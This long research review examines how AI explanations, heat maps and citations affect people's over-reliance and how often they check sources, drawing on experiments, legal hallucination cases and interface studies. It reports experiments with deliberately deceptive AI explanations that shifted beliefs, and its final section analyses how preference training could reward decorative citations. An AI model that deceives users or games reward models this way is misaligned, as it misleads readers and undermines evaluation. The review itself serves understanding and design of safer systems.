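For false headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding the reasons raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding the reasons lowered it by another 0.72. The reasons added to the harm, but in both cases the verdict alone had more than twice their effect.

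Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it may not be a fair one. If someone already believes a true headline, their belief can rise only a little when an honest AI confirms it, but it can fall a lot when a deceptive AI denies it. One of their published trivia examples also has its labels reversed. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this mistake.

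*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva et al., 2023) tested whether deliberately poor explanations persuade people. In the study, 300 people rated ten statements about health, and a simulated AI then gave its verdict on each, which was wrong for half of them. One group saw no explanation. Another saw implausible explanations, which were vague, supported the opposite conclusion or discussed something unrelated, such as cats when the statement was about humans. A third group saw plausible explanations from ChatGPT.

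Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards the AI's verdict when it came without an explanation, 60% when it came with an implausible one, and 69% when it came with a plausible one. So implausible explanations barely changed how persuasive the verdict was.

This result seems to contradict the idea that any explanation will do. But 29% of the people who saw implausible explanations complained afterwards that the answers did not match the questions. These obvious faults may have cancelled out any effect of having an explanation. Eiband and colleagues used explanations that were empty but not absurd, which may be why their results differed.

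When the AI was wrong, the plausible explanations misled people more than the implausible ones. The AI gave a wrong verdict on five statements. Before its advice, the average opinion was right on three of them. It was still right on those three after a bare verdict, but on only two after implausible explanations and none after plausible ones.

### Noticing errors in the reasoning

People trust reasoning less when they notice errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted error, which was a missing important step, a contradiction, or a mention of something that was not in the picture or text. People said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement and their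 trust from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

In Park and colleagues' study, trust fell by about a point on average when the reasoning contradicted itself or contained an invented detail, and even a missing step lowered it significantly. They emphasise that people can keep trusting flawed reasoning, but the problem was with people who missed the error. Their average trust was 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, whereas people who noticed the error averaged 1.99.

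Some of that gap may come from people disliking the AI's verdict, not from noticing errors. They may have looked harder for a mistake, or reported one because they disagreed. Participants also answered questions about errors before questions about trust, which probably made them read more critically than they would at home. Everyone saw some reasoning, so the experiment didn't test whether adding reasoning raises trust compared with showing only the verdict.

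Tone had a smaller effect. Park and colleagues rewrote the reasoning to sound hesitant, neutral or confident, using phrases such as "without doubt" in the confident version. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hesitant versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These figures combine sound and flawed reasoning, so a confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, including ones that weren't there.

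### Explanations with the evidence beside them

Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment produced the most direct null result. Its 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's predictions, half of which were wrong, and could open the two documents behind each prediction. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict repeated.

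| | Verdict repeated | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct prediction | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong prediction | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

People who saw an explanation of the verdict relied slightly more on both right and wrong predictions, and people who saw an explanation of the uncertainty relied slightly less on both. This pattern is consistent with small shifts in response bias, but none of these differences between the groups was significant, and they could easily be chance. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the repeated verdict, but the explanations did not significantly change their trust in the system or their confidence in their decisions.

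Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to over-reliance when people have the evidence available. That seems plausible, but the study is too small to rule out a moderate effect, because the 4-point difference in the use of wrong predictions has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. People with full explanations were also less likely to open both documents for every claim, so they may have partly relied on the explanations in place of the evidence.

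### Why the results differ

The most important difference between these displays is probably whether they let people see when an answer is wrong. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, students accepted a wrong answer about how many field goals a kicker had made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned two together and a third a few sentences later. The model did not highlight the third and answered "two". A student who checked only the highlighted phrases would have found that they matched the answer.

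In another example, the model highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights show where the numbers came from, so they can't reveal an error in the calculation. They may even distract readers from the error, because the highlighted numbers are correct.

Written reasons can expose an error if they fail to support the conclusion. Danry and colleagues found that people's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation did not logically support the AI's verdict, but they found no significant difference for true headlines. In Park and colleagues' experiment, readers noticed contradictions and invented details much more easily than missing steps, presumably because they had something to find. But missing steps were the most common fault when Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to examine reasoning from six models, appearing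 in roughly 56% to 68% of the samples. Some of those steps may have been too obvious to need stating.

A visible warning helps only people who can interpret it. The clinicians who saw heat maps over irrelevant features needed to know that a map highlighting bone was a reason to doubt a lung diagnosis, and they needed enough confidence in their own reading to overrule the AI.

Expertise helps, but not reliably. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study made a diagnosis before they saw the heat map, and they rarely considered changing it. The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, yet they often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Confidence in one's own knowledge may not help at all. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly believed false headlines slightly more after reading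 a deceptive explanation, though some of them may have been overconfident rather than knowledgeable.

The difficulty of the task also matters. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, marks on the X-ray made little difference to radiologists in most cases but appeared to help them considerably in the hardest one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, tested this more systematically with mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, because following the AI's explanation was much less work than solving the maze. People could check the answer to an easy maze almost as quickly without an explanation.

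## How often people check the evidence, and why they do not

Readers usually have to open a source to find out whether it supports an answer, and in ordinary use they rarely do. Psychologists have offered several explanations, most of which treat this as a failing, though leaving most answers unchecked can also be sensible.

### Clicks on cited sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults from 1 to 31 March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of their visits to these pages.

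The true rate may be a little higher. Chapekis and colleagues counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched one of the first three links in the overview. They collected the overviews on 10 and 11 April, when Google may already have changed some of the links. On a phone, an overview may not display sources until the user taps a button.

People can also check an overview by clicking on an ordinary search result, and they clicked on one in 8% of visits to pages with an overview. Some who clicked were probably checking the overview, but others may have ignored it. On pages without an overview, people clicked on a result in 15% of visits. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the length and wording of the searches. But Google doesn't choose at random which searches get an overview, so the study can't show that overviews caused the gap.

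Many Google searches are so trivial that few people would check the answers. Ouyang and Narechania gave 12 undergraduates more reason to check by asking them to put questions to nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The researchers did not mention the references. ChatGPT's references had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22% and 12%. The students were still satisfied with most of the chatbots, giving them average scores above 4 out of 5.

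Twelve students are too few to show how people in general behave. In their paper, presented in April 2026, Ouyang and Narechania also don't explain what the rates are percentages of. The 12% figure could mean that students clicked on 12% of the references, which would be about one per answer, since ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in their audit. That would be a fair amount of checking. The figure could also mean that students clicked on a reference in 12% of the answers and opened nothing for the rest.

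Neither hovers nor clicks measure checking very well. Hovering over a citation often brings up the source's title or address, which may be enough to show that a medical claim comes from a forum. But the mouse may only be passing over the citation. A click shows that somebody opened the page, but not that they found the relevant passage. People can also check an answer without touching a citation, by asking a colleague or comparing it with what they already know.

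### How researchers check references

Even academics, whose job includes checking sources, do not always check their own citations. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of the 84 who answered the relevant question, 48 said they always verify that a cited paper contains the claim. Thirty-nine of the 94 said they had pasted a reference from the internet without checking it, though only 13 did so often.

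A broken link doesn't always make researchers suspicious. Xu and colleagues asked 75 researchers who use AI what they do when it gives them a reference with a broken link. Forty-five said they assume the paper exists and look for it by hand, while 24 said they assume the AI invented it and discard the reference.

Peer reviewers appear to do less checking than authors. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, seven check the reference list carefully, 18 skim it and five don't look at it. Only two frequently click on a link to see whether a cited paper exists. Reviewers who look at references mostly check whether important work is missing, which won't reveal an invented paper.

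With so few reviewers, the share who don't check carefully could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The survey also relies on self-reports, and Xu and colleagues warn that respondents may exaggerate their diligence. They write elsewhere in the paper that participants who used AI inserted more invalid citations, but the survey covered habits and contains no such result.

### Automation bias

The most common explanation for not checking is automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and found that this bias leads to errors of omission and commission. A doctor makes an error of omission by overlooking a fracture because the software didn't mark it, and an error of commission by treating a healthy bone because the software did.

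Parasuraman and Manzey think attention is central to both automation complacency and automation bias. When people have several tasks at once, they pay less attention to the one a machine is handling. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias in the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

A study of mammograms shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

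| Experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists didn't have to open anything to check a suggestion, because the mammogram was in front of them. The effort of clicking therefore can't fully explain over-reliance. However, the system was a simulation, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, or less careful with a system that is nearly always right.

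The term "automation bias" partly names the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because its definition includes not looking for information. Parasuraman and Manzey's theory of attention avoids this circularity and predicts that people will check less when they are busy. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that "complacency" is often the wrong diagnosis. They argue that people who make these errors may be trying to decide under uncertainty, and that how they use the computer depends on the case, their skill and the system's design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

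People can also rely on AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. People who don't check an AI's sources may be doing either, since they may accept or ignore its answer without looking at them.

### The copying-machine experiment

Another explanation is that people respond to the form of a reason and ignore its content. The best-known evidence comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a copying machine. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had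 more.

| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. A citation that nobody opens might work the same way, by looking like a reason to believe the answer. But for a large favour, the empty reason made no difference. People seem to have paid more attention to the reason when agreeing was more inconvenient.

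The result for small favours is also weaker than its fame suggests. The comparison between giving no reason and giving an empty one involves only 30 people, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more studies at copying machines. In one study of 82 people, fewer agreed to the experimenter's request when the reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick, so they must have listened to the reason. The other two studies did not replicate the original result. Researchers still cite the 1978 paper. In 2024, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, a blog post on Columbia University's statistics site, reported 1,514 citations, many of them unsceptical.

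Even if the original result is correct, letting someone use a copier isn't the same as believing them. Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app study is closer to the question and found a similar pattern for trust, but it was also small.

### Things that look scientific

People may also treat the appearance of evidence as a sign of its quality. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included a statement about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument. Novices and students, but not neuroscience experts, found the explanations more satisfying with the brain science, especially when the explanations were bad. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in non-experts in 2015.

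The evidence that brain images persuade people is weaker. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that a brain scan made the reasoning in a science article seem better. Michael and colleagues tried to replicate this in 2013, with ten experiments and nearly 2,000 people, and found little or no effect.

In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts, one of which contained a meaningless equation. Many rated an abstract more highly when it included the equation, but people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. Weisberg and colleagues' experiment also found that people who could judge the material were not impressed by it.

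Irrelevant photographs can also make a claim seem true. Newman and colleagues found in 2012 that people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts are in the same family as peaches if they saw a photo of macadamia nuts. A 2015 follow-up found this effect when each person saw some claims with photos and some without, but not when each person saw only one kind. Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust even though each participant saw the same number every time, so citations may not need this contrast to have an effect. If they did, they should have little effect on users of a product that attaches them to every answer.

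None of these experiments measured whether people checked the evidence. They suggest only that people who are already impressed may see less need to check, and the failed replications show that a scientific appearance doesn't always impress people.

### Trust as a decision not to monitor

Not checking may also be part of trusting someone. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes trusting people as letting them take care of something you value, with some freedom to decide how. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter but watch every minute on a camera haven't really given the babysitter that freedom. On this view, it is odd to ask people to trust a system and also check everything it produces.

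Baier also distinguishes trust from mere reliance. An alarm clock we rely on can disappoint us, but only someone we trust can betray us. It isn't clear that a chatbot has the goodwill that Baier's kind of trust requires, so users may be relying on it more as they would on a clock. In that case, they need some evidence that it works, from their own checks or someone else's.

### What checking costs

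Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. If each check takes t seconds, a share p of answers is wrong, and a check of a wrong answer exposes the error with probability s, the average time needed to find one error is

t / (p × s)

Suppose a check takes 60 seconds, 5% of answers are wrong and every check of a wrong answer exposes the error. Then finding one error takes 60 / 0.05 = 1,200 seconds on average, or 20 minutes. The table shows how this time changes with the error rate and the quality of the checks.

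| Wrong answers | Every error exposed | Half of errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1% | 100 minutes | 200 minutes |

Checking every answer isn't worth it if an error would cause the reader less than 20 minutes of trouble. Someone who wants to know which year a film came out can reasonably accept the answer without checking it. Checking an answer with ten citations to long documents would also probably take more than sixty seconds.

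Readers can find errors faster by checking the answers that seem most doubtful. Suppose half of the wrong answers are among the most doubtful 20%. Of those doubtful answers, 12.5% are wrong, so finding an error takes 8 minutes instead of 20. Someone who checks only those answers would open sources for one answer in five and could still be using their time well. A low click rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless.

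If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, they should check more when they have more to gain, and some evidence suggests they do. Langer and colleagues' participants were harder to persuade with an empty reason when the favour was large. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Wharton School experiment in which feedback on each task and cash for correct answers both made people defer less to faulty AI.

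But neither measure eliminated the problem. In another experiment that Scientific American describes, people in a simulation classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile at them. A robot then gave them random feedback. Their first judgements were mostly accurate, but they reversed most of the ones the robot disagreed with. The researchers believe the participants took the task seriously, so higher stakes don't always make people resist bad advice.

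### When not checking is a mistake

Saving time does not justify skipping checks when errors are rare but very harmful. If 1% of answers about drug doses are wrong, and a wrong dose does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 hours of the reader's time, then a one-minute check saves an average of 10 hours. Yet checking will seem pointless to most people, because it almost never finds anything. A reader who checks 50 such answers has a 61% chance of finding no errors.

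The person who saves time by not checking may also not be the one harmed by an error. If a doctor doesn't check a dose suggested by an AI, for example, it is the patient who is harmed if the dose is wrong.

The defence also fails for evidence that nobody checks. A reader who accepts a 5% error rate has to get that figure from somewhere. Readers of an encyclopedia can skip its footnotes partly because other people have read them and complained about the bad ones. A chatbot may write an answer for only one person, so if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

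People can also wrongly assume that somebody else has checked. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 86 of the 94 researchers said authors were mainly responsible for making sure references are genuine. A reviewer who thinks this may leave the checking to the author, and a reader may then trust the references because the paper passed review.

Checking a sample of answers can solve this problem with much less work than checking every answer. At 60 seconds each, an auditor can check 200 answers in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If 5% are wrong, the audit will find about ten errors. That is little benefit to one reader for so much work, but it gives everyone who uses the product a useful estimate of the error rate. Reading the sources can't show whether the model used them, so s is zero for that question.

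### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have an unusually good reason to check their citations, because judges and opposing lawyers may look them up. Yet in 2023, a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Hicks reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up.

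This figure comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gave his total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

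Delays in finding decisions may explain some of the decline. In the spring, Charlotin told Scientific American that he was seeing about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, which is lower than his current figures for the first two quarters. If he is still adding older decisions, the figures for recent months will rise too.

Charlotin's database can't show how often people fail to check. Its page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains that the database doesn't cover every fake citation in court filings. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing, and it includes people without legal training. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction.

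An invented case should be easy to catch, since a lawyer only has to look it up. Suppose a filing cites 20 cases, each takes a minute to find, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $100. In Vaquill's count, the median payment among American lawyers who had to pay anything was $3,000. Even for a lawyer who cares only about this payment, checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to pay is more than about 3%. The client, who could lose the case, has much more at stake.

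Lawyers may underestimate that chance, especially if they use tools made for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools, though they may have improved since.

Some people fail to check evidence even when they know it might be invented. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that a precedent in one of his filings was invented. He promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

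Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo or small. Lawyers there may have less time and fewer colleagues to check their work. But small firms are very common, so the figure doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless than others.

Lawyers at large organisations make the same mistake. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The Guardian understands that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search.

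Hicks also warns of AI errors that are harder to spot than fake cases, such as arguments that subtly hurt the client. A lawyer has to read a real case to find out whether it supports an argument. If reading each case takes ten minutes and 2% of the cited cases don't support the argument, finding one bad citation takes more than eight hours on average.

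## Choosing displays that reduce over-reliance

The simplest way to stop a bad display from misleading people is to remove it. Getting people to check the displays that remain is much harder, and the designs that help most are often not the ones people like.

### Removing displays that fail an audit

Whether a display fails depends on how the product presents it. If a company says that a heat map shows what its model relied on, but covering the highlighted area affects the model's output no more than covering random areas, the company should remove the map. A citation that supports a claim is worth keeping even if the model never used it, because readers can check the claim against it. The company should then tell readers that the product found the source after writing the answer.

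Software can also remove individual citations. Suppose a system's answers contain 100 claims with one citation each, and 20 of the citations don't support their claims. A checking program removes 16 of those 20 but also removes 8 good citations.

Citations left = 100 − 16 − 8 = 76

Unsupported citations left = 20 − 16 = 4

Share unsupported = 4 / 76 = 5.3%

The share of bad citations falls from 20% to about 5%, but readers lose 8 usable citations. If the program leaves the claims in place, 24 now have no citation, and 16 of those originally had a bad one. A missing citation is therefore a strong warning if readers notice it, so the interface should mark the gap, for example with the words "no supporting source found".

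Readers may check citations less once they see fewer bad ones. The table shows how many bad citations they would accept if they recognised every bad one they opened.

| Share of citations readers check | Bad citations accepted, no filter | Bad citations accepted, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 4 |
| 1% | 19.8 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.4 |

People who check 1% of citations, roughly how often Google's users click on a source in an AI Overview, benefit from the filter even if they stop checking altogether. But a law firm that checks 90% would accept 4 bad citations instead of 2 if its staff stopped checking because of the filter. They would have to keep checking at least half to avoid doing worse than before.

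The 4 remaining bad citations are probably more convincing than the 16 the program caught, so readers who open them may miss the problem too.

### Making answers easier to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. The paper's example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI highlights a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in the research don't allow this kind of check. For example, highlighting the words that made a model call a hotel review fake doesn't let anybody confirm that the review is fake.

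Fok and Weld sorted 29 experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and looked at whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| | People and AI together did better | Unclear whether the explanation helped | Did not do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow it | 0 | 3 | 21 |

Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and the striking pattern they found includes only five successes. An explanation could also reduce over-reliance without meeting the demanding standard of beating both the person alone and the AI alone. Some explanations let people verify only one kind of answer. In a maze, for example, a highlighted path that runs into a wall shows that the path is wrong, but not whether there is another way out.

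On their view, whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision. It matters more to a developer looking for faults in the model. Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers fits this view, since people could look up the fact on the linked page.

An exact quotation is useful mainly because it makes an answer faster to check. When 5% of answers are wrong, a quotation that cuts each check from 60 seconds to 10 reduces the average time to find one error from 20 minutes to 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Some errors show up only in the surrounding text, so the quotation should link to its place in the source.

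*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that checks whether quotations in an AI's answer appear in its source documents. It underlines close matches in green, partial matches in yellow and weak ones in red, and a click opens the source at the quoted passage. The tool marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red. The researchers read those 84 and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the AI had invented. They didn't review the green ones, so nobody knows how many bad quotations were marked green. A green line also shows only that the words are in the document, and a real quotation can still fail to support the claim.

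Twenty-six people who work in film, journalism, games and similar fields each tried two versions of the tool, one with the underlines and one with only numbered citations. With the underlines, they trusted the tool more (5.11 instead of 4.58 on a 7-point scale) and hovered over citations or quotations more often (21.4 times instead of 3.5). But they opened only slightly more sources (2.6 instead of 1.8), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

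The rise in hovering is less impressive than it looks, because about 95% of the hovers in the underlined version were over the underlines, which the other version didn't have. Hovers over the numbered citations fell from about 90 to 30 across all participants. More encouragingly, people who hovered over both kinds of citation returned much more often to underlines that signalled a poor match than to green ones.

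### Claim-level links and citation layouts

A finer-grained display breaks an answer into separate claims and links each one to its evidence. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this. It also marks unsupported claims and shows which points from the source papers the answer left out. They compared it with an ordinary interface that showed the quoted passage when users clicked a highlight. Twenty-six researchers at NASA used both while editing AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration.

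| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

People trusted the AI less with PaperTrail but edited its text about as much as before. Lack of time is one likely reason. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task, the system was slow, and more than half the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote that having so little time made them rely on the AI more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also think that learning a complicated interface left people with less attention for the writing.

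However, the measure of reliance may have missed a benefit. It compares the wording of the draft with that of the edited version, so a person who checks a sentence and finds it correct gets the same score as one who never reads it. One participant made no edits but asked the AI questions to verify the text. The study therefore can't show whether people left fewer errors in the final text, and with 26 participants it could also have missed a moderate change in editing.

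A display that marks gaps also needs software that rarely misses evidence, or it may mark supported claims as unsupported. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their program for extracting claims from scientific texts, it found 88% of the claims in one collection and 62% in another, though the labels in the second were unreliable.

The layout of citations seems to matter less for trust than for how people use the sources. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question with the help of an AI that searched the web. They compared the same four layouts as in their earlier study and found no significant effect on trust. People who had to open a list to see the sources spent an average of 69 seconds reading them, compared with 23 seconds for those who saw a card when they hovered over a citation. The card already showed the title, the website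 and a short extract, which many people probably felt was enough. In every layout, people opened less than one source per question on average, even though they had to cite at least four in the essay.

The sidebar helped people combine sources, but only when the AI gave many citations. Its effect on this part of the essay score, relative to the list, was about

−1.53 + 0.07 × number of citations

so it became positive at around 22 citations over the whole conversation. The average participant saw about 26. A language model graded the essays, and the number of citations depended partly on what people asked, so the exact turning point is uncertain. Still, a designer whose product usually gives three or four sources has little reason to add a sidebar.

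Even an easy check fails if people use the same AI that gave the answer to check it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants who could have consulted outside sources asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer, so a button that opens the source passage is safer than one that asks the model "are you sure?".

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people stop and reason before they can continue. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong.

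Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. The table combines these three forcing designs and shows the results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
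| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance considerably, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people without any AI. For the whole task, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to asking people for their own answer first.

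The forcing designs probably also made people reject more right suggestions. They raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which should have added almost 5 points to overall accuracy. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, so people must have lost about 5 points on the other three-quarters. If those estimates are right, the two effects balance when the AI's accuracy p satisfies

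0.19 × (1 − p) = 0.05 × p

which gives p = 79%. With a more accurate AI, forcing people to think first would lower the total number of right decisions, although it could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The loss on right suggestions is small and uncertain, so 79% is only a rough guide.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked them slightly less, but that difference was not significant. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes a day for someone who makes 100 decisions, so it makes sense to save it for decisions where errors have serious consequences.

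A later experiment suggests that the kind of thinking matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and wrote a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step in the plan were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both seemed no better and perhaps worse. This supports the general idea, but it isn't a replication of the earlier experiment, because the task and the designs were different.

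Answering first doesn't always protect people either, as the physicians who used CORA showed.

### Warning people

Warnings are easy to add, and they can increase checking for some tasks. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then used it for both kinds of task. Those who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's summaries. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students verified ChatGPT's maths answers.

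Some students said they already trusted AI to do maths, and some said the time limit had stopped them from checking more. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, concludes that "awareness alone isn't enough". But ignoring a warning can be reasonable. AI has become much better at maths, and a student who has seen it solve many problems correctly has some reason to think the warning is out of date. Checking more also doesn't guarantee that people find more errors.

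A warning can lower trust in AI without doing much to protect people from misleading content. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 1,223 people took part in two experiments with a misleading article written by AI. Some first read a warning about AI's limitations, which in the second experiment explained that AI can invent statistics, quotations and studies. The warning lowered trust in AI-generated information in general, but the article influenced people's reasoning about as much as before. Correcting the article's specific claims reduced its influence, and only the correction and the warning together removed it completely. In a product, a mark beside the claim that failed a check is closer to a correction than a line at the bottom of the page saying that AI can make mistakes.

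Warnings work better if they tell people what to do. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation. The training didn't help them tell true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. People are also more likely to disregard a warning that interrupts them during a task.

Displays of the model's confidence have a similar problem. Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertainty made people trust answers less, whether the model's confidence was high or low. A good warning should lower trust mainly in the less reliable answers.

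### What users reward

Companies often train language models on people's choices between answers. They first train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. If people prefer answers with more citations whether or not the citations support anything, this process will reward decorative citations.

Suppose people choose the answer with more citations 57% of the time, even when the extra citations are irrelevant. A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula would learn to give that answer a bonus of

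ln(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28

The language model could then earn the bonus by adding irrelevant citations, which are easier to find than good ones. This worry is realistic because irrelevant citations had almost the same association with winning votes as supporting ones in the Search Arena data.

But this is inferred from a correlation and doesn't directly show that training has had this effect. Developers may also check separately whether citations support the claims and penalise bad ones, which would remove or reverse the bonus.

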